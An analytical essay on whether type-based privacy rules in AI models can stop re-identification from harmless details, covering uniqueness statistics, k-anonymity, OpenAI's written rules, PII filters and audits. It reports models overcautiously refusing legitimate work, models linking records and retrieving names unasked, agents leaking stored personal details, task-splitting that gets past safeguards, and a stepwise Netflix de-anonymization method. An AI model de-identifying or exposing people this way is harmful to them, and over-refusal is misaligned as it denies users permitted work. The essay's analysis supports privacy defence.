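# Refusal rules based on sensitive data types and the re-identification of people from harmless details

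## The question and the terms it needs

Developers of AI models often protect people's privacy with category-based rules, which refuse, mask or allow information according to its type. The model refuses to state listed types of information about a private person, such as their health, religion, home address or passport number, or separate software removes this information from the text. But unlisted details can also identify a person, and since the 1990s researchers have repeatedly identified people in supposedly anonymous records by combining such details. The question is whether refusing to state listed types of information can prevent this, now that AI models can combine the details themselves.

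Suppose a debt charity removes clients' names from its case files and lets volunteers question an AI model that can open them. A curious volunteer asks about one client. The model refuses to give the client's illness or address, which are on its list of sensitive data types. It does tell the volunteer that the client is a nurse, lives in a certain small town and plays the oboe, since none of these details is on the list. The volunteer finds the programme of the town orchestra's last concert, which names one oboist, and sees the same name on the local hospital's staff page. The volunteer now knows whose debts and other details are in the file, and may find the withheld address in a phone book.

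### The terms

A direct identifier is a detail that identifies one person by itself, such as a full name, a passport number or a personal email address. A quasi-identifier is a detail that many people share but that helps to single out one person when combined with others, such as being a nurse, living in a particular town or playing the oboe. Whether a detail is a direct identifier or a quasi-identifier depends on the context. *De-Identifying Government Datasets* (Garfinkel, Near and colleagues, 2023), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, uses a definition on which a direct identifier singles someone out "within a specific operational context", and that context includes whatever outsiders know or can look up. For example, "the oboist" is a quasi-identifier in a large country but almost a direct identifier in a town with one small orchestra.

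A sensitive category is a type of information that a law or a company lists for extra protection because its exposure can cause harm. Illness is the usual example, though many illnesses are too common to be much help in finding a particular person. A detail can also help someone find a person without being sensitive, as in the oboe example.

The concert programme and the staff page are auxiliary information, which is anything an outsider already knows or can look up and can join to the details in hand. Linkage means matching details in one source with details in another because they concern the same person. Garfinkel and colleagues describe a hospital that removes names and patient numbers from a table of test results but leaves in the room and time of each visit. Anyone with a second table of rooms, times and names can re-identify the patients. The hospital cannot know whether such a table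 exists, which is why the guide recommends the term "de-identification" instead of "anonymization". The ten-year retrospective *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets* adds that designers of privacy mechanisms often underestimate the power of auxiliary data.

The anonymity set is the group of people who fit everything known so far. Cooper, Tschofenig and colleagues (2013), in *Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols*, define it from the standpoint of a particular observer, to whom the people in the set look the same. If S(x) stands for everyone whom the detail x fits, the client's anonymity set is the overlap

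S(nurse) ∩ S(town) ∩ S(oboe)

and each further true detail either leaves the overlap as it was or shrinks it. When one person remains, the observer has found the client. The best-known example is the medical record of William Weld, then governor of Massachusetts, which Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024), in *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques*, retell. The agency that bought health insurance for the state's employees had released their health data without names or addresses. Latanya Sweeney, a graduate student, compared it with the voter roll of Cambridge, where Weld lived. Six people on the roll shared Weld's date of birth, three of those were men, and one lived in the right postal district. The attack cost $20.

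### Finding a person and learning a fact

Re-identification means working out which real person an unnamed record, text or description is about. Attribute inference means working out an unstated fact, such as age or illness, about a named or unnamed person. Either can happen without the other.

Fioretto and colleagues show how someone can learn a fact about a person without knowing which record is theirs. In their hypothetical table of state employees, ages appear as broad ranges and postal codes are shortened, so each row matches at least three others on both. An outsider who knows that an employee called Marcia is in one group of four cannot tell which row is hers. But all four rows have a credit score in the "Fair" band, so the outsider learns Marcia's band anyway. The debt charity's volunteer did the opposite and identified the client without deducing any hidden trait.

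Inferring personal details about someone often helps to identify them. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent (a model that can use tools such as web search) old search histories without names. The agent first guessed a rough profile, such as a likely job and location, then used it to look for the person. Ko and colleagues still treat naming someone as the harder task, because the agent has to gather clues, rule out other candidates and support one identity with evidence. They describe this task as a function that takes the text without direct identifiers and the auxiliary information, and returns a proposed identity and the evidence for it. Garfinkel and colleagues report that some statisticians would treat both kinds of leak as the same thing, a confident inference. The distinction is still useful for judging lists of sensitive data types,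 because a rule against discussing someone's health may well stop a model from guessing an illness without stopping it from finding a name.

### The model as source and the model as investigator

Discussions of AI and privacy often run together two settings in which a list has quite different work to do.

In one setting, the model is the source. It holds information about a person and gives out details that look harmless, which somebody else then combines. The charity's model is a source whose information came from files, but a model can also hold facts from its training text. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, describes these facts as learned associations between a person, a property and a value, such as "this nurse", "instrument" and "oboe". Staufer notes that people who appear rarely in the training text tend to blur into groups, so for an obscure nurse, a file the model can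 open will often be much more reliable than its memory. Safeguards for the source setting can simply be lists of data types. *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (2026) presents a defence that covers birthdays, email addresses and home addresses, three types that were especially prone to leak in its measurements, and leaves broader categories for later work.

In the other setting, a user gives the model details about an unnamed person, and the model combines them to work out who the person is. *Beyond Memorization* (2023) points out that a model can repeat from memory only what was in its training data, but it can draw inferences from any text a user gives it. Because the user already has the details, a rule against disclosing listed types of sensitive data would keep little from them except the person's name.

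Most experiments on re-identification with AI models concern the model as investigator. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, took interviews with scientists that the AI company Anthropic had published with identifiers removed, and used ordinary models with web search to link six of 24 to specific scientific works. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) estimates that its agents correctly re-identified at least nine of the 125 scientists in the same collection. Nobody outside Anthropic has the true names, so both counts rest on the researchers' own checking. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, got round this by generating 822 artificial interviews about real people whose identities they knew. They also found that the auxiliary information can sit inside the investigator: with web search switched off, three models still named the right person in 15 to 28% of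 the interviews. (The people concerned had all publicised themselves on the web forum Reddit, which must help.)

The balance is different in AI privacy research as a whole. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, sorted 1,322 papers from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. They put 48.4% under leakage of training data, which treats the model as a kind of data store, 5.8% under attribute inference, and 0.2% under the gathering of scattered public facts about a person. Plenty of work therefore covers models as sources, but most of it tests whether a model will repeat stored data. Whether a model will give a string of harmless answers that someone else could combine is a different problem. The investigator experiments fill part of this gap, because they measure how easily a person can be identified from details that are already out, and whoever combines a model's answers may well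 be using a model to do it. The experiments do not measure how often a model reveals such details about a private person in the first place.

### The argument against lists

The case against relying on category-based rules runs as follows.

1. A category-based rule judges an item of information by its type.
2. Whether details identify someone depends on how few people share all of them.
3. No list can cover every identifying detail without blocking most ordinary talk about people.
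4. The joining often happens where the rule does not look.
5. So the rule cannot reliably prevent re-identification.

According to the first two premises, the rule measures the wrong thing. "Plays the oboe" is the same type of information about a Londoner as about a villager, so the rule treats both alike, although the villager's anonymity set is far smaller. The size of an anonymity set depends on the combination of details and the population, so it can't be determined from a single detail alone. This is nearly true by definition, and the dispute is mainly over whether real rules ignore as much as premise 1 implies. That depends on how companies word them. A rule that also took into account who was asking, and what they already knew, would partly avoid the problem.

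Adding occupation, town and hobbies to the list would not repair the rule, because of premise 3. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest version of the reasoning. Brown and colleagues consider software that removes private information from text before a developer trains a model on it. The software has to know in advance what counts as private, and people can express the same fact in endless ways. In their example, Alice tells Bob that she is getting divorced. Deleting her message achieves little, because Bob asks about custody of the children in his reply and then tells Charlie. Brown and colleagues conclude that the software will either leave in too much private information or remove almost all the text. They are writing about secrets in general, but their argument also applies to identity, perhaps more strongly, since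 Garfinkel and colleagues hold that "all information is potentially identifying information". If the longer list stopped a model from mentioning anyone's job or town, the model could not summarise a local newspaper.

Still, premise 3 may be stronger than its supporters need. A list could be useful without covering every identifying detail, as long as the details left over usually fit a good many people. Whether any workable list does this has to be measured. Wen and Li tested entity masking on a sample of interviews that models had been able to re-identify. The masking software finds and removes listed kinds of words, such as names and places. After masking, at least one model still named the right person in 85.3% of the interviews. Counting any one model's success as a failure of the mask is a severe standard, but the result is still far from protection.

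Premise 4 takes a different form in each setting. When the model is the source, the volunteer joins the details in a browser after the model answers, so no rule about the model's answers can cover that step. When the model is the investigator, it does much of the joining itself as it searches and compares, before it answers. Wen and Li told models to respect privacy and then read their search records. In 37% of the responses that withheld the name, the model had already retrieved it, and in 58% it still described what was distinctive about the person. A user may also never ask for a name. Li reports that splitting the job into innocent-looking tasks gets past existing safeguards. Ko and colleagues gave models two small tables, one with the identities removed, that had exactly one person in common, and asked an ordinary business question that needed both tables. Claude 4.5, an Anthropic model,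 linked that person's two records in 70 to 80% of cases, depending on the type of clue, though nobody had asked it to. No model refused any of these requests.

### The reply

A defender of lists can grant most of this and answer that a rule need not be perfect to be worth having. Few safeguards of any kind are reliable in the sense the conclusion uses. Withholding an illness has some value even if a determined person could find the patient another way, because many curious people would not make that effort. Despite their criticism, Brown and colleagues accept that removing specified items reduces the risk, though they call the extent unknown.

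Defenders of de-identified data have long made a similar case. ITIF (2014), a technology-policy think tank in Washington, pointed out that organisations regularly publish survey data with the names removed and that nobody was known to have re-identified the respondents. This is a fair point but a limited one, because people who re-identify someone for bad reasons have no reason to announce it. By 2023, Garfinkel and colleagues reported that journalists, activists and malicious actors were using such techniques, particularly on commercial location data. ITIF was also arguing about whether an attacker needed more than programming and basic statistics, whereas Li needed just a few prompts in plain English.

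The defender's better evidence is recent. When Wen and Li added a privacy instruction, the share of interviews in which models named the right person fell from 75.1% to 21.6%, the largest drop of any defence they tried. In most cases, someone who saw only the model's answer would not have learned the person's name, whatever the search records contained. It is less clear that lists caused the improvement. The instruction that Ko and colleagues tested forbade matching records across files and did not name any types of information to withhold. When a user asked for a particular person, it cut successful linkage from 85% to 2% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and from 98% to 3% for Claude 4.5. GPT-5 still completed 82% of its legitimate work, down from 87%, but Claude 4.5 fell from 99% to 45%, mostly because it refused things it should have done.

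## What AI models' privacy rules actually judge

The argument against lists started from the premise that a category-based rule judges information by its type. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes the rules it wants its models to follow, which makes this premise easy to check. Those rules consider whose information it is, where it came from and what the user is trying to do, as well as the type of information. Hardly any of them depends on how many people fit a set of details, though, so most of the argument still holds. Other companies may word their rules differently, so these findings may not apply to all of them.

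### OpenAI's written rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a long set of principles with examples of good and bad answers. OpenAI calls it a "formal framework for model behavior" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), so it is evidence of how the company wants its models to behave, which may differ from what they do. The privacy rule described here dates from October 2025. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, but its *Model Release Notes* (2026) do not mention privacy among the changes.

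Under OpenAI's rule, a model must not answer requests for "private or sensitive information about people", even if the information is somewhere online. Neither users nor the businesses that build products on the model can switch this off. OpenAI adds that what counts as private depends partly on context. A model should give a user the office phone number of the mayor of Toronto but not the mayor's personal mobile number. It should also list estate agents in Plano, Texas, with their contact details. All of these requests involve phone numbers, and the right response depends on whether the owner expects strangers to use the number. OpenAI marks a refusal to help with the estate agents as a violation, so it evidently worries about a well-known fault of crude lists of sensitive data types, which is that they block contact details people published in order to be contacted.

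In another example, a user who wants to approach the staff of a company called Acme about a partnership asks for everyone's email address, home address, phone number, Social Security number and credit card details. The approved answer doesn't mention the email addresses, declines to give the rest and suggests another way to start the conversation. OpenAI rejects both a flat refusal and an answer in which the model collects employees' names from LinkedIn, guesses their email addresses from common patterns, sends test messages to see which ones bounce and looks up their homes on a public property map. This is the closest the privacy rule comes to forbidding models from combining scattered public facts. But the user asked outright for several listed types of data, so the example doesn't settle what a model should do when neither the separate facts nor what they reveal together is on any list.

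None of the rule's examples involves an unnamed person. Suppose a user describes a nurse who plays the oboe in a certain small town and asks who it is. The user is asking for a name, and names are not usually private. A model could reasonably treat this name as private because context counts, but it would be just as reasonable not to.

The rule also has an exception for material that the user supplies. If a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a table of names, class years and phone numbers, the model should produce it. OpenAI reasons that rearranging something the user already has adds very little risk, especially since ordinary software could often do the same. The model should use only what is in the material and not infer anything missing from it.

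That reasoning works well for one directory but less well for two files about the same people, one with names and one without, like the tables that Ko and colleagues gave to models. The user already has every fact in both files but may not know which row belongs to which name, and the model would supply that link. Perhaps the link counts as a missing part that the model should not infer. But every word of the answer would come from the user's own files, so a model could also apply the exception.

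A separate rule covers confidential material, including files that a business or user has connected to the model, so it would apply to the debt charity in the previous section. Without permission, the model must not share such material, even in paraphrased forms "that could enable reconstruction". This standard depends on what the recipient could infer, whatever the type of information. However, it protects the confidential text from being reconstructed, which is different from protecting the identity of someone described in it. The charity had also given its volunteers permission to ask about cases. The rule might stop the model from reading out a whole file to a volunteer, but it doesn't clearly stop it from mentioning the oboe.

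OpenAI's advice on tools comes closer to addressing the problem. It says that before a model sends sensitive data to an outside service, it should consider how sensitive the data is, whether the recipient is trustworthy, the tool's side effects and whether the user agreed to send it. In OpenAI's example, a user wants an outside service to analyse customer feedback and a summary posted on a public blog. The model warns that publishing the analysis could expose individual customers' responses, and it offers to remove identifying details and show the user a draft. This is the right concern, but the first step in the model's plan is still to find out which data types the feedback contains.

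The user's purpose also matters. A model should refuse to help a user who reveals an illicit aim, even if it would give someone else the same information. If the aim is unclear, the model should normally assume good intentions, and it should never ask about intent in order to decide whether to refuse. This spares ordinary users from having to explain themselves, but a stalker can get round this particular rule by not giving a reason.

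OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, are addressed to users, who can lose access if they break them. These rules are mostly about acts. Users may not "aggregate, monitor, profile, or distribute" other people's private or sensitive information without authorisation. OpenAI also bans some uses by name, such as:

- building facial recognition databases without consent;
- identifying people by their biometric data in public spaces in real time;
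- classifying people by their behaviour or traits, which includes inferring sensitive attributes;
- inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons.

The policies name attribute inference, at least for sensitive attributes, but they name re-identification only in its biometric forms. There is also a general ban on attempts to compromise other people's privacy, which most readers would probably take to cover unmasking an anonymous writer. Read literally, though, "aggregate" applies only to information that is already private or sensitive, and a job, a town and a hobby are neither. A model also may not be able to enforce such a policy by itself. OpenAI accepts that a model will often know too little to judge whether users have the right to share the material they upload, and says it may rely on monitoring and blocking outside the model.

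Premise 1 therefore needs amending, because these rules start from the type of information and then adjust for context, source, act and stated purpose. The amendment doesn't affect the rest of the argument, which only requires that the rules don't account for how few people share all the details.

### Where a rule acts, and by what means

A written rule has no effect until something applies it, which can happen at three points. A user might ask a model with web search to identify the author of an anonymous blog about nursing.

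The model can refuse the request before doing any work. At that point it has only the user's message, and a cautious user can ask for something vaguer, such as local orchestras with an oboist who works in a hospital. A rule can also act at each search or other tool call, where it could stop the model from looking for the concert programme, but that search looks harmless. Finally, a rule can act on the answer. A name is easiest to catch there because it appears in the draft, but by then the model has already found the person, as it had in many of the searches that Wen and Li recorded.

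Tool calls also matter when the model is the source of the information, because an agent that can send email or post to a website can pass on personal details without showing them to its user. A check on the agent's replies would miss these disclosures.

There are also three common ways to apply a rule. Developers can train the model on examples of good and bad answers until it tends to refuse the right things. A trained model can use the whole conversation, which it needs for a rule that depends on context as much as the one about the mayor, but its behaviour can change with the wording of the request. A business can instead put the rule in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. This is cheap and can make a real difference. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Popovic et al., 2025), a platform that runs more than 40 safety and security tests on AI models,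 found that Google's Gemini 2.0 protected personal data poorly, especially when its system prompt contained no privacy policy.

The remaining method is a separate filter, a program that checks text going into or out of the model and removes or blocks parts of it. It does not depend on the model following its rules. Most filters look for "personally identifiable information" (PII), which in practice means a list of data types.

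Presidio, a free toolkit from Microsoft, is a typical PII filter and works in two stages. First, a set of recognisers scans the text for particular types of information. Some types, such as email addresses and phone numbers, have recognisable patterns. For some types, such as payment card numbers, the software can also check the digits with arithmetic. It doubles every second digit of a card number, starting with the last but one, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits. The total for a genuine number is divisible by 10, so about nine in ten random strings of digits fail. Names and places have no such pattern, so the toolkit finds them with a small language model trained to label words in a sentence. Every match gets a type, a position and a confidence score. Nearby words can raise the score, so a nine-digit number is more likely to count as a passport number if it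 comes just after the word "passport". In the second stage, the software replaces, masks or encrypts the matches that score above a chosen threshold.

Given the sentence "Anna Berg, a nurse from Millbrook, plays the oboe; ring her on 555 0134", a filter with the usual settings should remove the name, town and phone number and leave "nurse" and "oboe". The business running it could add recognisers for occupations and musical instruments. But the filter handles each match separately, so it can't detect when removing them would matter. This is probably part of why masking did so little in Wen and Li's test.

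A filter of this kind fits premise 1 almost perfectly. It is the most purely category-based rule in common use, much more so than any rule OpenAI has written for its models.

### What models refuse in practice

A company might write a subtle privacy rule and still end up with a model that reacts mainly to the type of data. The best recent evidence of this is *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026), an audit of the long-term memory of five commercial agents: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika.

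The researchers invented two users and gave each of them 83 personal details, from passport number to favourite food. They chose rare values so that an agent was unlikely to guess one correctly. In June and July 2026 they fed the details to the agents through ordinary-looking conversations, or in pasted text that contained words such as "remember". Then they tried to get the details back, sometimes by asking directly. In other prompts they set the agent a task that needed the detail, demanded that it complete a sentence within 60 seconds, or claimed to be authorised and in a hurry. They measured refusals only on these less direct prompts. Another AI model sorted the answers, and it agreed with human labels on 99% of a sample of 500.

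Refusals followed data type quite closely. The agents refused on grounds of privacy, safety or policy most often for identifiers, at 31.3%, and rarely for preferences, at 4.8%. The identifiers were names, email addresses, phone numbers, card numbers and official document numbers, so this group is nearly the same as direct identifiers. Preferences included hobbies and diet, which are typical quasi-identifiers. They also included sexual preferences, which almost any list of sensitive data would cover, so the low figure can't be explained only by harmless topics such as diet. The rate of these refusals also differed greatly between agents, at 27.5% for Gemini and 2.5% for Replika.

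As far as an agent could tell, the users in this test were asking for their own details. The figures show which types of data make an agent cautious. Agents might well show the same caution when a user asks about somebody else, but Jarin and colleagues did not test that. Refusing to tell users their own phone number protects them only if someone else is using the account, though the prompts were pushy enough to make that suspicion reasonable.

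The wording of the request also made a difference. Copilot did not reveal a user's age when the researchers asked for it, but did when they gave it a task that required the age. Replika withheld health details when asked directly but revealed them every time a task required them. Naming a sensitive data type in the request may trigger the refusal, or the direct question may have failed to retrieve the memory. The results don't distinguish between these explanations.

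The most worrying result for the source setting came from email. Gemini was the only one of the five models that would send messages by itself, so Jarin and colleagues tried to make it reveal stored details to an outside recipient. It leaked 71% of the details at least once, but only 10% of the identifiers. The leaked details included home address, postal code, immigration status, blood type and the names of relatives. Any sensible list of sensitive data types would include some of these, so if Gemini follows such a list, it is a short one. A recipient who had someone's postal code, immigration status and blood type could often identify them without a passport number. The researchers designed the prompts to cause a leak and present the result as a proof of concept, so it doesn't establish how often Gemini does this in normal use.

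Experiments with images give a messier picture. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MultiPriv*, tested more than 50 models that can interpret pictures, in English and Chinese. Some of their questions asked a model to read personal information out of an image, such as the number on an identity card. These are the shares of such questions that four commercial models refused in English, as percentages:

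| Type of information | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity documents | 3.4 | 7.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Health | 0.0 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Finance | 1.7 | 0.7 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| Location | 6.2 | 5.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Property | 5.1 | 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Social | 31.8 | 9.8 | 4.1 | 0.2 |

Here the models were generally more likely to refuse to give "social" information than the contents of identity documents, which looks like the reverse of what the memory audit found. But the social category includes phone numbers and email addresses as well as hobbies, occupations and religious beliefs. The refusals could be mostly about phone numbers, in which case the two studies would agree. Refusal rates are also mostly low, perhaps rightly, since the user supplied the image and, under OpenAI's exception, models should help with material the user supplies. All four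 models date from 2025 or earlier.

GPT-5 refused 28.8% of English questions about which direct identifiers an image contained, but 3.8% of those about indirect identifiers, a group close to quasi-identifiers. This difference fits a rule based on a list of sensitive data types. In Chinese, however, GPT-5 refused fewer than 1% of either kind of question, so data type was clearly not the only influence. Nobody would write a privacy rule that depends on the language of the question, which means at least some of this behavior must be accidental.

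Sun and colleagues also found signs that models refuse more often when they have to join pieces of information. They made up 40 people, each with ten images and a written profile, and asked questions that required a model to connect several items. Averaged over the models, refusal rates were 2.6 to 4.0% for recognising or reading information, 7.9% for matching known details to the right person, and 11.2% for simple inferences, such as whether two pictures showed the same individual. GPT-5 refused about 45% of the joining tasks, but was right 91% of the time when it did answer, so lack of ability did not explain its refusals. It refused 30% of these tasks when set to think briefly and 68% when set to think at length.

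This finding is among the more encouraging for defenders of refusal, because no list of data types would tell a model to hesitate before connecting records. That hesitation may not extend to the oboist's case. In one of the researchers' examples, the model has to find a patient's home address from a medical report. It reads the patient's name on the report, finds a vehicle licence in that name and copies the address. The name is a direct identifier, and the address is a listed type of data. A chain made entirely of harmless details might cause much less hesitation.

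### How tests score a refusal

Developers tend to improve what they can measure, and a common way to measure privacy is to count refusals by type. The PII awareness test that Deniz and colleagues include in their platform has 560 privacy-related questions in seven categories. A model passes a question if it withholds the sensitive information and fails if it discloses it. The score is just

number of passes ÷ number of questions

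and a higher score counts as better privacy.

This test works well for checking whether a model will disclose a bank account number, but it can't detect re-identification because it scores each answer separately. Suppose two versions of the charity's model both refuse every request for a listed data type. One tells the volunteer about the client's job, town and oboe, while the other stays vague about them. Both score 100%, although only the first lets the volunteer find the client.

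The score can also mislead in the other direction. If a question asked for a mayor's office phone number and the test writer hadn't marked it as public, a model would pass by refusing and fail by giving the number, as OpenAI's own example does. The platform has separate tests for excessive refusal, but a developer who looked only at the privacy score would have no reason to fix the problem.

Deniz and colleagues run three other privacy tests. One checks whether a model leaks email addresses from the archive of the energy company Enron, and another uses court records in which names, dates and places are labelled. Both again cover listed types of data. The third, which is closer to the mayor example, compares a model's judgements with people's views about what is appropriate in a given context. It contains 196 of the 1,756 questions in the privacy group and scores each situation separately,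 whereas a test for the oboist's case would have to combine all of a model's answers about one person and count how many people still fit them.

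## Why ordinary details identify people

Premise 2 of the argument against lists holds that whether details identify someone depends on how few people share all of them. When researchers count the people who fit a set of details, they often find only one. The premise has held up well in tests on census tables, film ratings, phone records and card payments, but researchers still disagree about how often a combination that fits only one person leads anyone to that person's name.

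### Three facts from a form

After finding Governor Weld's record, Latanya Sweeney used 1990 census data to estimate how many other people could be identified in the same way. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) reports that 87% of the US population were probably the only people with their combination of sex, date of birth and five-digit ZIP code (the American postal code). The figure was 53% with town in place of ZIP code, and 18% with county.

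A rough calculation shows why the first figure is so high. About 340 million people now live in the United States, in some 33,000 postal areas. Allowing for two sexes and about 29,000 possible dates of birth, which covers ages up to 79, there are 1.9 billion combinations. If the population filled them evenly, the average number of other people who share someone's combination would be

340,000,000 ÷ (33,000 × 2 × 29,000) ≈ 0.18

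If people have random combinations of details, and each person shares theirs with λ others on average, the chance that nobody else shares yours is e^(−λ). For λ = 0.18, that is about 84%.

Real populations are uneven, which lowers the share of people who are unique. Suppose one postal area has 1,000 residents and another has 19,000. For the average size of 10,000, the formula gives 84% again. But 95% of the residents live in the larger area, where only 72% are unique, so the true share across both areas is 73%.

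Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, allowed for this by using census counts of how many people of each sex and age lived in each area. If n people of the same sex and birth year live in one area, and births are spread evenly over the year, the expected share with a birthday to themselves is

(364/365)^(n − 1)

Golle added up the results for the whole country and got 63% for 2000 and 61% for 1990, the year of Sweeney's data. The percentage of people who are unique falls quickly as the date of birth becomes vaguer:

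| Date of birth given as | With sex and ZIP code | With sex and county |
|---|---|---|
| Year only | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Year and month | 4.2 | 0.2 |
| Full date | 63.3 | 14.8 |

Golle could not explain the gap between his 61% and Sweeney's 87% without more detail about Sweeney's method, but guessed that the 1990 census's coarser tables for ZIP codes contributed. Sweeney's paper suggests a simpler reason. Sweeney divided each postal area into age groups and compared each group's size with the number of possible combinations of sex and birth date. For ages 19 to 24, there are 2 × 365 × 6 = 4,380 combinations. Sweeney counted everyone in a group of 4,380 or fewer as probably unique, and no one in a larger group. But in a group of exactly 4,380, each person shares a combination with about one other on average, so only about 37% are unique. Most groups in a postal area are below the limit, so the method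 counts too many people as unique. In large counties, it also misses unique people in groups above the limit, which would fit the much closer agreement there (18% against 14.8%).

Golle's figure is therefore the better one to use, although recent work on AI, including *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, still quotes 87%. By either figure, three facts from an ordinary form are enough to single out most Americans.

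The risk of being identified also varies widely between places, which the national figure doesn't show. Golle advises anyone who wants to stay anonymous by giving a false age and ZIP code to claim to be a 21-year-old man at Camp Pendleton, a military base in California, because 4,099 other men fit that description. Sweeney found the opposite in a Chicago ZIP code that was mostly a retirement community. Fewer than 12 residents were under 65, so even that ordinary detail nearly identified a person.

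### The same sum in bits

Researchers often measure identifying information in bits. One bit halves the number of candidates, so picking one person out of N takes log₂ N bits. Picking out one US resident takes a little over 28 bits, and Hayes (2014) calculates in a column for *American Scientist* that picking out one person in the whole world takes 33. A detail shared by a fraction p of the population supplies −log₂ p bits.

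In the even-spread example, sex supplies 1 bit, the postal area 15.0 and the date of birth 14.8. The total of 30.8 is about 2.5 bits more than the task needs, and 2^(−2.5) gives the earlier figure of 0.18. Cook calculates 29.7 bits for the same three facts in *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate*. Having 28 bits does not guarantee that someone is unique, because one other person, on average, still matches.

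Bits are useful here because they add up. Someone can collect 28 bits from a few rare details or from many common ones, so no single detail has to reveal much.

### A nurse who plays the oboe

A cautious company could put date of birth on its list of sensitive data types, so consider a case that needs no listed type at all. Suppose the debt charity's client lives in a town of 40,000 adults, where 1 in 50 is a nurse and 1 in 2,000 plays the oboe. The town then has about 800 nurses and 20 oboists, and the expected number of other nurses who play the oboe is

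40,000 × 1/50 × 1/2,000 = 0.4

If the details in a model's output are expected to fit 0.4 people besides the client, the chance that they fit no one else is e^(−0.4), or about 67%. If the output also includes the client's left-handedness, which roughly one person in ten shares, the expected number of others drops to 0.04 and the chance rises to 96%.

Multiplying the fractions assumes that the details are independent, so that nurses are as likely as anyone else in town to play the oboe. This can easily be wrong. If the hospital has a wind band that recruits its own staff, several of the 20 oboists may be nurses, which would make the client harder to identify than calculated. Some details also overlap heavily. Once the volunteer knows the client is a nurse, learning that the client works at the hospital narrows the search very little.

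Treating details separately can also underestimate how much they identify someone. Knowing that someone is a man halves most groups, but it reduces a group of nurses to perhaps a tenth, so it supplies more than 3 bits of information instead of 1. Cook gives the example that women live longer, so a man of 95 is rarer than the separate figures for sex and age would imply.

Sweeney concludes that the rarity of individual details generally does not predict the rarity of their combination, which has to be counted in the whole population. The census makes this possible for age and sex, but nobody publishes a count of nurses who play the oboe, so applying premise 2 to a conversation would usually require an estimate.

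### Hiding people in groups

People in small groups are easier to identify, so one remedy is to put everyone in a larger group. Pierangela Samarati and Sweeney proposed this in 1998 and called it k-anonymity. A table is k-anonymous if every row has the same quasi-identifiers as at least k − 1 other rows. The publisher achieves this by leaving out some details or making them vaguer, for example by giving ages in ten-year bands.

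Suppose the charity publishes this table, in which k is 3:

| Row | Age | Part of town | Cause of debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30–39 | North | Gambling |
| 2 | 30–39 | North | Gambling |
| 3 | 30–39 | North | Gambling |
| 4 | 40–49 | South | Divorce |
| 5 | 40–49 | South | Illness |
| 6 | 40–49 | South | Job loss |

A neighbour knows that a certain 34-year-old from the north of the town is a client. All three matching rows list gambling as the cause of debt, so the cause is revealed, just as Marcia's credit band was. A 45-year-old client from the south is better protected, because the matching rows list three different causes. Both groups satisfy k-anonymity equally well, because its definition covers only the quasi-identifiers.

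The protection can also fail when two organisations publish tables about the same people, even if both follow the rule. Fioretto and colleagues imagine that Marcia is a customer of a company that helps people improve their credit scores, and that this company sells its own table, also with k = 4. Someone who knows that Marcia is in both tables can compare the rows for her age band and region. Only one credit score, 613, appears in both tables for that group, so the row with that score in each table must be hers.

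*The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* (Barth-Jones, 2012) warns that making data k-anonymous can distort the relationships medical researchers are looking for, often without their noticing.

A more basic difficulty is that the publisher has to decide in advance which columns an outsider might know. A publisher can plausibly do this for a table with age, sex and postal code, but much less so for a table with a column for every film a company rents out.

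### The Netflix attack

In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, published about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers and offered $1 million for a better way of recommending films. It removed all subscriber information except the ratings and their dates. Netflix told customers that they probably couldn't find themselves in the data even if they knew all their own ratings, because it had released only a small sample and altered some of it.

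*Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) showed that an outsider could identify a subscriber in an anonymized set of film ratings from a few of that person's ratings. The attacker knows some films the subscriber has watched, with rough ratings and dates, and might have learned these from a chat at work.

1. The attacker scores every record in the release. A record earns points for each film on the attacker's list that it contains, and more points the closer its rating and date are to what the attacker knows.
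2. Rare films count for more. The attacker multiplies the points for each film by 1 ÷ log n, where n is the number of subscribers who rated it. A film with 100 ratings therefore counts 2.5 times as much as one with 100,000.
3. The attacker adds up the points. A mistake on the list costs the right record some points but does not rule it out.
4. The attacker compares the best score with the second best. If the gap is more than 1.5 times the standard deviation of all the scores, the attacker accepts the best record. Otherwise the attacker concludes that there is no match.

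The third step makes the attack much more practical than looking for someone who matches every detail, where one false detail would rule out the right person. The fourth step guards against false matches. This was especially important here because the release included only about one in eight Netflix subscribers, so the attacker's target would usually be missing. Narayanan and Shmatikov tested this safeguard by deleting a target's record and running the attack again. With enough information about the target, the attack correctly found no match in most cases.

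Eight ratings were enough to single out 99% of the records, even if two were completely wrong and the dates were off by up to 14 days. Two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough for 68% of the records. For the rest, those two ratings still reduced the missing information from 19 bits to about 3, equivalent to a shortlist of eight. An attacker who knew no dates could single out 84% of subscribers from eight films outside the 500 most popular, even if two were wrong.

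This worked even for subscribers with ordinary tastes. Ninety per cent of them had rated at least five films outside the top 500, because there are so many of these films that almost everyone has seen a few. Each one has hundreds of other viewers, but very few people have seen the same combination of them. For most subscribers, no one else in the data had even a moderately similar list of films.

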